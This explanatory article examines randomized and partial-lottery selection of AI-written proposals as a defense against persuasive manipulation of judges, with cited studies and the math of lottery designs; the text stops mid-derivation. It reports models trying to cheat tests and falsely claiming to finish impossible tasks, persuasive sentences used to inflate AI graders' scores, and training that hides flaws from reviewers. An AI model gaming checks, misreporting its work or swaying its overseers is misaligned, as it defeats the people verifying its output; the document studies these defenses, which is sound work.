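# Randomized selection of AI proposals as a defense against persuasive manipulation

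## Many AI proposals and few checks

Randomized selection of AI proposals uses chance to choose some or all of the AI outputs that people examine closely when they cannot examine them all, rather than taking only those that look best. It is meant to defend against persuasive manipulation. An AI system that can make weak work look strong benefits from that skill only to the extent that people decide what to check or use by how it looks. Random selection gives appearance less weight, so it should make the skill less useful. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Much of it comes from research funders that award some grants by lottery and auditors who pick some cases at random, and little comes from direct tests on AI systems.

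A *proposal* is any AI output put forward for people to adopt or act on, such as a research idea, a proof, a plan or a software change. *Verification* is a check that shows how good a proposal is but takes substantial time or resources, such as an experiment, a replication or a long expert examination. One unit of verification is a *slot*. There are fewer slots than proposals, so judges have to choose what to verify based on a quicker, less demanding look. The judges may be people or other AI systems, and either can mistake a convincing proposal for a good one. A *manipulated proposal* is one that its author, or the process that trained its author, has made look better to the judges than it is. This doesn't require intent, because training on human ratings can push a model toward whatever raters like.

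### The OpenAI mathematics release

Mathematics provided a clear case of scarce checking. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other fields. The company withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

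The manuscripts cost little to produce. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimated that this comes to about $100 to $1,000 per result, but stressed that the estimate was very rough. If it is even approximately right, the computing for all 372 results cost less than $400,000, not counting the problems the model failed to solve.

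The results take work to read. One manuscript, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (which govern how the prime numbers are spaced), runs to 199 pages. Another settles a famous question about equations in fractions in 62 pages, but it depends on two other new results from the same release. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 papers that needed repairs, in addition to the three withdrawals. They regard that as normal for frontier mathematics, and it probably is, but someone still had to find each fault.

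The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton drew the harshest conclusion in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They argue that the cost of producing arguments has fallen to nothing while human attention remains finite, so a release on this scale turns mathematicians into unpaid moderators for a private company. They report that readers must spend days on a manuscript's definitions before they can tell whether the model understood the question. The essay is a polemic, and it also claims that a proof no human can read is not a proof. One can reject that claim and still accept that a result costing a few hundred dollars to generate can take several specialists weeks to examine.

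OpenAI soon changed its practice in a way that fits this arithmetic. Its next release, later in October, contained three results. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reported that the company had already given them to expert "shepherds." A single proof in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, had a vetting committee of five physicists. In early November, they hoped to publish the computer-checkable version first and leave the 1,147 written pages for later, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). No field has enough people to vet 722 manuscripts this way.

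### What a machine check settles

The physicists could put the computer version first because mathematics, unlike most fields, has proofs that a computer can check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing exact definitions, statements and proofs. A formal proof in such a language breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can confirm each one. The aim, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, is to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture." The checker tests only whether a proof is correct, so the quality of the writing does not affect the result.

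This kind of verification used to be slow but is getting faster. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof needed fixes, grew past 500 pages, and was not formally verified until November 2026. By contrast, Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days that September, a job the company said in November it could do in 30 hours. When the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 minor, correctable errors that human referees had missed in 47 published papers.

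About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Leech and colleagues counted 42% of results as having a complete Lean certificate, and Quanta Magazine counted about a third as having formal proofs. These counts did not all measure the same thing, and OpenAI had promised to add more code over time. By every count, more than half of the release depended on human readers.

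Even where the code exists, a person has to decide whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. Xena gives the example of a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so setting all three numbers to zero refutes the statement. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and only a reader who knows the real theorem will notice the difference. An expert can see this error at a glance, but other statements take far more work to check. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, rests on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library.

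In the OpenAI release, around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume that the code verifies the main theorem. One manuscript announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary in the paper. Xena gives no reason to think that the remaining tests will fail, only that people have not yet run them all. DeMillo and Lipton worry more about the checker, and point to bugs that let Lean accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another well-known open problem. Such bugs matter, but engineers can repair each one once for everybody, whereas someone has to check what the formal statement means for every new theorem.

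So people need to judge only the statement of a machine-checked proof, not the argument, but they have to judge every part of a research plan. Whether an experiment deserves a year of laboratory time depends on whether its question matters and whether its method will work, and no program can confirm either one step by step. A safety argument, meaning a written case that an AI system is fit to use, is even harder to check because it has to predict behavior in circumstances that nobody has tried. Physics already differs from mathematics in this respect. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, mentions its "fuzzier notions of proof" and its greater contact with the real world. Mathematics without formal code has a similar problem. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on its attempts at ten research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledged that correctness there "is hard to establish without expert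 review." The more a decision rests on judgment, the more a persuasive output can gain, so even easily available formal proof does little to protect the decisions most exposed to persuasion.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI's manuscripts were manipulated proposals, and the sign error looks like an ordinary mistake. The release is evidence that checks are scarce. This scarcity makes manipulation useful, because judges who could verify everything would not need to rely on appearances.

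### Competing for a check and avoiding a check

What manipulation can gain depends on what happens to the proposals that nobody verifies.

Suppose first that people use only verified proposals. A laboratory has a long list of AI-written ideas, tests a few and acts on the ones that work. Untested ideas have no effect, so the purpose of manipulation is to get an idea tested. This is *competing for a check*. The check limits the damage, because an experiment on a worthless idea fails and nobody builds on it. But the laboratory loses a test it could have run on a better idea, along with whatever it would have learned. If that happens often enough, verification stops producing much of value even though every check works as it should. The closest precedent is research funding. Funders receive far more applications than they can support, reviewers can be swayed by a well-written application, and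 some funders have responded by drawing lots among the applications that reviewers consider good enough.

Now suppose that people use unchecked outputs anyway. A company whose AI agents write more code than its engineers can read will put much of that code into service unread and examine a small part closely. A faulty change does its harm by escaping notice, so the purpose of manipulation is to keep the change from being picked for review (*avoiding a check*). The loss is then a bad output in use, rather than a wasted slot. That output may stay in use for a long time, and other work may be built on it. Auditing is the precedent here. A tax authority accepts most returns as filed and examines a sample, and the chance of being sampled gives people a reason to file honestly.

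A proposal's *selection probability* is its chance of receiving a slot for checking. When proposals compete for a check, a manipulator wants this probability to be high and can raise it by making the proposal look good. Looking good also helps a manipulator who wants to avoid a check, because it tends to lower the probability when examiners look where something seems wrong. A random draw that ignores appearances removes this advantage in both cases. It stops manipulators from capturing the slots by looking good, and it leaves even the most reassuring output with some chance of being examined.

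Real work can involve both at once. In mathematics, manuscripts compete for specialists' attention while other manuscripts already build on them. Of the three withdrawn papers, one contained the error and the other two were withdrawn because they relied on it. Axiom's formalization of the finite simple groups raises a similar issue on a larger scale. Its statement draws on an AI-generated library in which about 5,600 lines contain the essential definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. According to the post, the strongest evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem with them. That is decent evidence against an honest mistake, but it would be weaker against an output that someone had designed to pass.

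### A running example

Suppose a research group receives 200 proposals from AI systems but can check only 20, and it uses only proposals it has verified. Ten of the proposals are manipulated, and the manipulation works so well that the judges give all ten top scores. The other 190 are honest and vary in quality.

If the group ranks the proposals and verifies the top 20, all 10 manipulated proposals are certain to get a slot, using half of the group's capacity for verification. The 190 honest proposals share the other 10 slots, so their average probability of selection is 10/190, or about 5%.

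If the group ignores the scores and draws 20 proposals uniformly at random, every proposal has a selection probability of 20/200, or 10%. The expected number of manipulated proposals among those drawn is

10 × 20/200 = 1.

Manipulation now gives a proposal no advantage, since every proposal has the same chance of being selected. A single draw can turn out better or worse than the average. About a third of the time it includes none of the ten, and about one time in fifteen it includes three or more.

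The uniform draw protects against manipulation, but it also ignores everything the judges know, so the best proposal has the same one-in-ten chance of being checked as the worst. Suppose that half of the 200 proposals are honest but hopeless, and that any competent judge would see this in a minute. On average, the draw then wastes 10 slots on them, half of the group's checks and as many as manipulated proposals took under ranking. Whether randomization is worthwhile therefore depends on how much of the judges' real knowledge a selection rule can keep while reducing the gains from manipulation.

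In a *partial lottery*, judges score the proposals, the scores set each proposal's chance of a slot, and a random draw decides which ones get in. The group can use this method to exclude hopeless proposals without guaranteeing a slot to the ones that impress the judges most.

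## How persuasion distorts human selection

Ranking proposals and verifying the top ones works well as long as judges notice most of the flaws. Suppose that 60 of 200 proposals are sound and 140 are flawed, and that judges catch 90% of the flawed ones. They reject 126 proposals, which leaves 74, of which 14 (19%) are flawed.

Now suppose that developers have trained the AI systems writing these proposals on the judges' past ratings. Fixing a flaw raises a rating, but so does hiding it, and where hiding is easier, training will tend to produce hidden flaws. If the judges now spot only half of the flaws, 70 bad proposals pass along with the 60 sound ones and make up 54% of the total. The judges are as careful as before, but they cannot see the remaining flaws, so a second review of the same kind removes few of them. Demanding a higher score may even remove sound proposals that are less polished.

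### The counting argument

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In the 2022 essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the researcher Jan Leike suggested building an AI system just good enough at this research to help with the rest of it. In a discussion of the essay on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter objected that choosing the strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer.

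Another commenter put numbers on the problem. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible documents of 10,000 bits. Perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them are coherent English, 2²⁰⁰ of those are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ are actually correct. These figures are illustrative guesses. If they held, a proposal drawn at random from the promising-looking ones would be correct with probability

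2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Each bit of information halves the number of candidates. The reviewer's judgment supplies 800 bits, narrowing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ English documents to 2²⁰⁰ that look promising. Finding the correct ones among these takes another 100 bits, which must come from some way of distinguishing correct documents from convincing ones, because selecting further for appearance doesn't help when all the remaining candidates already look promising.

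Longer review helps, but not enough under the guesses given in the discussion: 2³⁰⁰ proposals might pass a quick rating during training, 2²⁵⁰ might convince a leading researcher who thought for a day, and 2¹⁵⁰ might still convince that researcher after five years. Even after five years, there would be 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) persuasive proposals for every correct one.

The counting argument is weak because nobody draws proposals at random from all the persuasive ones. The commenter who proposed the numbers accepted that truth-seeking human researchers reach only a tiny part of that space, and that most of what they reach is correct. Another participant replied that the argument would count against human authors just as strongly as against AI systems. It also hardly depends on how well people can evaluate proposals, which this participant considered the deciding question. The objection is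 a good one. The counting argument shows that selecting for appearance is not enough, but how much extra selection for truth is needed depends on where the proposals come from. It may be little for a model that imitates existing human research and a great deal for one trained hard on reviewers' approval.

The same participant thought that fooling people is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that this quickly reverses when informed critics have time to look for flaws. The distinction matters because judges allocate slots after only a short look.

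Leike replied that he doubted unaided people could reject every bad proposal, though rejecting some good ones would be tolerable because more computing can produce more proposals. But an AI assistant could help judges by pointing out flaws that are too hard for a person to find. The plan then needs only the weaker claim that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. Another commenter mentioned debate, in which an opposing model explains how a proposal is misleading the judge, but considered it an open question how well this would work.

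Finding a real flaw does supply information about truth, so it could be a source of the missing bits. But an assistant's criticism is also an argument that a judge has to assess, so it helps only if sound criticisms convince judges more often than unsound ones do.

### Changing opinions and answers

AI systems can now change people's opinions more than skilled humans can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table gives the shift in agreement relative to that group, in percentage points, and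 how much further the AI systems moved people than the humans did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, each had about eight hours of paid preparation, and they competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterward they shifted opinions by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI did.

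In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People hardly noticed the false claims. The share of a persuader's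 claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

That finding probably also applies to written proposals. A model can very easily fill a research plan with specific claims, and a judge with only a few minutes cannot check each one.

The experiments are weaker evidence about whether an AI system could fool expert reviewers. The participants were paid members of an online panel, and policy questions have no agreed correct answer, so a changed opinion need not be a mistake. Reviewers know their field and can look things up. The AI's lead over human persuaders was modestly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points), and specialists may be much harder to persuade than either group. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation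 to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That is reassuring about lasting political influence, but it would not help a judge who assigns slots soon after the conversation.

A quiz comes closer to a reviewer's task because its answers can be wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 people answer ten two-option questions. Most chatted with a persuader as they answered, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 other participants. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. People chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did.

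Some of the people who answered wrongly after seeing Claude's deceptive arguments would have been wrong anyway, but those arguments did lower accuracy compared with people who took the quiz alone. Claude's persuasive advantage over humans was about three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones. The researchers had banned web searches, which a real reviewer could use. People also followed Claude less as the quiz went on and they saw that it was unreliable. Judges of research proposals get such feedback only when someone verifies a proposal that misled them.

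### Ideas that look better than they work

Proposals can also mislead judges when nobody is trying to persuade them. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether research ideas that reviewers liked as proposals held up when carried out. Each of 43 researchers received a randomly chosen idea about how to prompt language models. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours per idea running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust experimental details but not the core method. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Other experts had scored the same ideas before anyone tried them.

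The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed as follows.

| Measure | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After testing, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas scored higher on every measure before testing and lower afterward, although with only 43 projects the final difference could be chance. A laboratory that assigned slots by the initial scores would therefore have favored the AI ideas. In most cases, scores before testing correlated only weakly with scores afterward. AI ideas that excited reviewers more at first tended to excite them less after testing.

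The reviewers' comments suggest why. When they judged only the idea, they often assumed it would work and considered how interesting the result would be. They rarely examined the experimental design, and almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons and high computing costs. One AI idea won praise for a plan to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used an AI model as the rater instead, and a later reviewer counted the lack of human judgment as a weakness. Such changes affected six AI ideas and no human ones, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

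Nobody designed these ideas to deceive. A language model can easily write an ambitious plan, and reviewers gave credit for ambitions that the project could not fulfill. Training on human ratings might have encouraged such plans, though the study did not test that. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and current systems may well have better ideas. It also covered only one narrow kind of AI research. Still, it is some of the most relevant evidence on this question, because it compares experts' first impressions of proposals with the results of verification.

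### Persuading AI judges

A group with thousands of proposals may have another AI model do the first scoring. Models can score far more than people can, but wording affects their scores too. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models score solutions to mathematics problems from 0 to 5. The solutions contained deliberate errors, and the problems came from six benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to college-level questions. The researchers then added persuasive sentences that left the mathematics unchanged and compared the scores.

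The study tested seven techniques on every model and reported success rates for four of them, each across 24 combinations of model and benchmark. An appeal to consistency, which told the judge that the solution matched reasoning it had approved before, raised the average score in 22 of the 24 combinations, with an average rise of 3.55% in those 22. Citing an expert's approval raised scores by 2.49% where it worked, and flattery by 1.21%. A plea for sympathy worked in only seven combinations. These averages leave out cases where a technique failed, so they overstate the typical effect. The largest rise was 8%, when an appeal to consistency took GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score for wrong solutions to competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19.

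Larger models were not much harder to persuade. Combining persuasion techniques strengthened the effect, and instructions meant to counter it helped only partly. The newest judge was GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025, and later models may resist such crude sentences better. But Hwang and colleagues used fixed templates, and a capable model could tailor its arguments to a judge it knew.

Raising a score by a few percent is harmless if the proposal is far below the cutoff, but when scores bunch together, as they may for AI-written grant applications, it can lift a proposal past many others. Even before any persuasion, Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the larger judges, gave the wrong solutions to one benchmark an average of 3.48 out of 5. Some of that may be fair partial credit, but it leaves little room to separate a correct solution from a plausible failure.

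### Checking an AI that is usually right

Human judges also have difficulty with AI systems that are usually right, because each correct answer gives them another reason to trust the next one. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how it affects people who oversee an AI.

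Their first study had 192 participants answer questions that were hard for people without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 got 75% of these questions right, and the researchers told participants that it was correct most of the time but not always. Participants answered before and after talking with the model. Half first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

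In the second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. One group also received the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

These results give Leike's hope for assisted judges mixed support. Arguments for both sides improved judgment where it most needed improving, but the benefit disappeared in the overall result, which makes it a weak basis for choosing proposals. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier, more hopeful experiment on people working with AI help, and concluded that the people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Their own participants were not specialists, and GPT-4 is an old model. A current model could criticize answers much more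 sharply, but it could also defend a wrong answer more skillfully.

Judges may get worse at catching flaws after long hours of checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of research on automation and early studies of AI agents. It describes "approval fatigue," in which people who keep approving an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. In the studies it cites, users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced programmers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation. But it gives a reason to doubt that judges who catch nine flaws in ten at first will still do so after reading 200 proposals.

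### Where the remaining errors collect

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, combine several of these concerns in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They consider a plan to let AI agents do more and more of the research on making their successors safe. They argue that the agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if they are not secretly working against anyone.

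The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behavior in the world. Training on human feedback teaches an agent to produce work that people approve of, but on these tasks approval does not reliably indicate that the work is correct. Training therefore discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice and does nothing about the others, or even rewards them. The remaining errors are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

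Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents may make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers do not think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test to the model being examined. Agents also produce large volumes of work, which pressures reviewers to hurry. Papers by the same model may also share a hidden fault. If ten papers each suggest that a new system is safe but all depend on the same mistaken assumption, together they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent results. A group that picks the ten best-looking papers could easily pick ten that share such an assumption.

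The paper supports its reasoning with examples but doesn't measure where AI errors fall. It cites the developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. These figures show that models can try to appear successful when a task is impossible, but not that the results would fool a reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The study by Si and colleagues fits the argument better, because the AI ideas' weaknesses were largely in details that the first reviewers seldom examined.

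In most fields, later work exposes bad judgments, as when an experiment fails or another group cannot build on the result. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about safety assessments because a wrong one could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. They also consider remedies like Leike's, including methods that break a hard judgment into easier pieces. They reply that some of the pieces would still need human judgment, and that existing methods have no good way to combine evidence that shares the same uncertainties. They regard both as open research problems, so the case for assisted judges remains unsettled.

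### What a defense has to change

Longer reviews and AI critics are worth having because they can help judges notice a larger share of flaws. But if the proposals that look best to judges are still the ones selected, training against the improved judges will again favor flaws that they miss. Another defense is to make selection depend less on judgments that persuasion can influence.

The *reward for persuasion* is the increase in a proposal's selection probability from looking better without being better. Suppose accurate judges would have ranked one of the ten manipulated proposals in the running example last. If the group verifies the 20 top-scoring proposals, manipulation raises that proposal's selection probability from 0 to 100%. A uniform draw reduces the reward to zero, but only by ignoring what the judges know. A useful selection rule has to reduce the reward while still favoring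 better proposals.

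## How a partial lottery changes the reward for persuasion

Any rule that selects proposals by score can be plotted as a curve of selection probability against score. The reward for persuasion is the increase in selection probability that a proposal gains through manipulation. Under plain ranking, the probability jumps from zero to 100% at the cutoff, so manipulation is rewarded only when it moves a proposal across the cutoff. A partial lottery changes the shape of the curve, and designs differ mainly in where the probability still jumps.

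### Thresholds and guaranteed slots

The smallest change to ranking is to draw lots only among proposals tied at the cutoff. Suppose there are 20 slots and judges score in whole numbers. If 14 proposals score above 8 and 12 score exactly 8, the 14 receive slots and the 12 draw for the remaining six, so each has a 50% chance. If persuasion raises a proposal's score from 7 to 8, its chance of a slot rises from zero to about 50%, and one more point makes the slot certain. Drawing lots among tied proposals saves judges from inventing distinctions, but it hardly reduces the reward for persuasion.

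A larger change is to set a threshold and draw uniformly from the pool of proposals that reach it. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) reports that several funders do this, including the European Research Council. The curve is zero below the threshold and flat above it, at the number of slots divided by the size of the pool, so further polish does not improve the chances of a proposal already in the pool. (A quantilizer, which draws from the top-rated fraction of a reference set, has a curve of the same shape.) In the running example, judges could exclude the 100 hopeless proposals and draw 20 of the other 100. Each proposal in the pool then has a 20% chance, and the ten manipulated ones take two slots on average instead of ten.

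However, a proposal's chance of selection still jumps at the threshold, so persuasion shifts to getting bad proposals over it. This is easier than under ranking, because a bad proposal only has to look acceptable, not better than almost all the others. Suppose persuasion lifts 50 of the hopeless proposals into the pool. The pool grows to 150, each proposal's chance falls to 13.3%, and the 60 manipulated proposals now in the pool take eight slots on average. Under ranking, 60 proposals with top scores would take all 20 slots, so the lottery still does better. But its protection now depends on how well judges can keep bad proposals out of the pool.

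Some funders also accept the highest-rated proposals automatically, reject the lowest and draw lots only in the middle. The curve then has two steps. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight proposals and two awards. The top proposal wins one award, and the next two each have a 50% chance of winning the other. If a single reviewer raises the fourth-placed proposal's score by one point, it joins the draw and its chance rises from zero to one in three.

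Automatically accepting the top-scoring proposals protects excellent ones from bad luck in the draw, if top scores reflect excellence. But it also still rewards whatever impresses judges most. In the running example, suppose the group accepts the top ten outright and draws ten more from the 90 acceptable honest proposals. The ten manipulated proposals score highest, so all of them are accepted, just as they would be under ranking. The lottery only changes which honest proposals get the other ten slots.

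### Draws that reflect uncertainty

A group can also let the scores determine how many proposals enter the draw. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, developed such a method for Switzerland's main research funder. A statistical model separates each score into the proposal's underlying quality, the assessor's strictness and random noise. Writing θ for underlying quality, the expected rank of proposal *i* is

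ER_i = 1 + Σ_{j≠i} Pr(θ_i ≤ θ_j),

or one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is at least as good. The method then puts a 50% credible interval around each rank, a range that contains the true rank with 50% probability if the model is right. If there is money for seven proposals, the expected rank of the seventh becomes a provisional funding line. Proposals whose intervals lie entirely on the better side of the line receive funding, those entirely on the worse side do not, and those whose intervals cross it enter a draw.

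Heyard and colleagues applied the method to fellowship applications from February 2020. The medicine panel had discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. The method accepted five, rejected five and left four to enter a draw for the last two places. Three of the five panels needed no draw. The choice of a 50% interval was political, because the funder wanted to keep the draws small.

So the Swiss curve can rise from zero to 50% to 100% within a few ranks. The correction for strictness helps when one assessor is unusually generous, but not when the whole panel misses a flaw. The intervals are calculated from the scatter in the scores, and a shared mistake adds no scatter.

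The method that Goldberg and colleagues proposed in 2025, called MERIT, also starts with an interval for each proposal, such as the range from its lowest to its highest review. If two intervals overlap, the true order of the two proposals is unknown. MERIT considers every order that the intervals allow and chooses the selection probabilities *p* that do best in the least favorable one:

max over *p* of min over σ of Σ_i p_i · 1[σ(i) ≤ k].

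Here *k* is the number of slots, σ(i) is the rank of proposal *i* in a possible order, and the bracket equals 1 when that rank is among the top *k* and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the expected number of selected proposals that are truly in the top *k*. Suppose there are two slots and four proposals. One proposal is in the top two under every possible order, and any of the other three could take the remaining top-two place. MERIT always selects the first proposal and gives each of the other three a one-in-three chance.

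MERIT also guarantees that when one proposal's interval lies wholly above another's, the lower proposal never wins while the higher one loses, as can happen in a plain threshold draw. This will reassure applicants, but it assumes that a higher interval means higher quality. If a proposal has impressed every judge through manipulation, the guarantee protects it.

When a funder selects three of ten proposals, a tiny drop in one proposal's estimate can switch the Swiss method from selecting the top three with certainty to drawing uniformly among all ten. MERIT cannot change this drastically, but its selection probabilities can still jump when a small change in an estimate makes two intervals start or stop overlapping.

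Goldberg and colleagues (2026) measured these steps using real reviews. They took 353 Swiss grant proposals and papers accepted at two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and simulated selecting 10% of each set. They then changed one review by one point, searching for the change that moved the selection probabilities most. The table shows the largest resulting shift in any proposal's chance of selection, in percentage points.

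| Reviews | MERIT | Swiss method |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 31 | 53 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 32 | 63 |
| Swiss grants | 47 | 92 |

Shifts were also large when the simulation selected a third or half of the proposals, except that MERIT's largest shift was only 0.1 points when it selected a third of the ICLR papers. These are worst cases, found by a search with access to every score. Most one-point changes would have much smaller effects. A manipulator would seldom know which review to target, but it wouldn't need to know if it could add a point to many proposals at once.

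### The Clipped Linear Lottery

The 2026 paper proposes replacing the steps with a ramp, in a design called the Clipped Linear Lottery. Let u_i be proposal *i*'s score on a scale from 0 to 1, usually the average of its reviews. Its selection probability is

p_i = clip(w·u_i + b),

where "clip" turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. The slope *w* sets how quickly the chance rises with the score. The number *b* is the same for every proposal, and the group chooses it so that the probabilities sum to the number of slots, *k*. A random draw then picks exactly *k* proposals with these probabilities.

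Goldberg and colleagues give an example with four proposals, two slots, *w* = 2 and *b* = −0.6, where the selection probabilities are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The two middle proposals must therefore have scores of 0.4 and 0.7. If persuasion raised the 0.4 to 0.5 and *b* stayed the same, that proposal's probability would double to 0.4 and the probabilities would sum to 2.2, more than the two slots available. So *b* falls to −0.7. The persuasive proposal's probability then rises from 0.2 to only 0.3, and the other middle proposal's falls from 0.8 to 0.7. This assumes that the top proposal scores at least 0.85, so it is still certain to be selected.

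The main guarantee is *smoothness*. A rule is L-smooth if changing one review by *d* changes all the selection probabilities by at most L·d in total:

Σ_i |p_i(after) − p_i(before)| ≤ L·d.

If each proposal gets *r* reviews, changing one review score by *d* changes that proposal's average by d/r and its chance of selection by at most w·d/r before *b* is adjusted. Adjusting *b* can then change the probabilities by at most another w·d/r. The total change is at most 2w·d/r, so setting *w* = L·r/2 makes the lottery L-smooth.

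This also limits what a proposal can gain for itself. Suppose its chance rises by *g*. The probabilities must still sum to *k*, so the other proposals together lose *g*, and the total change is at least 2g. Smoothness then gives 2g ≤ L·d, or

g ≤ L·d/2.

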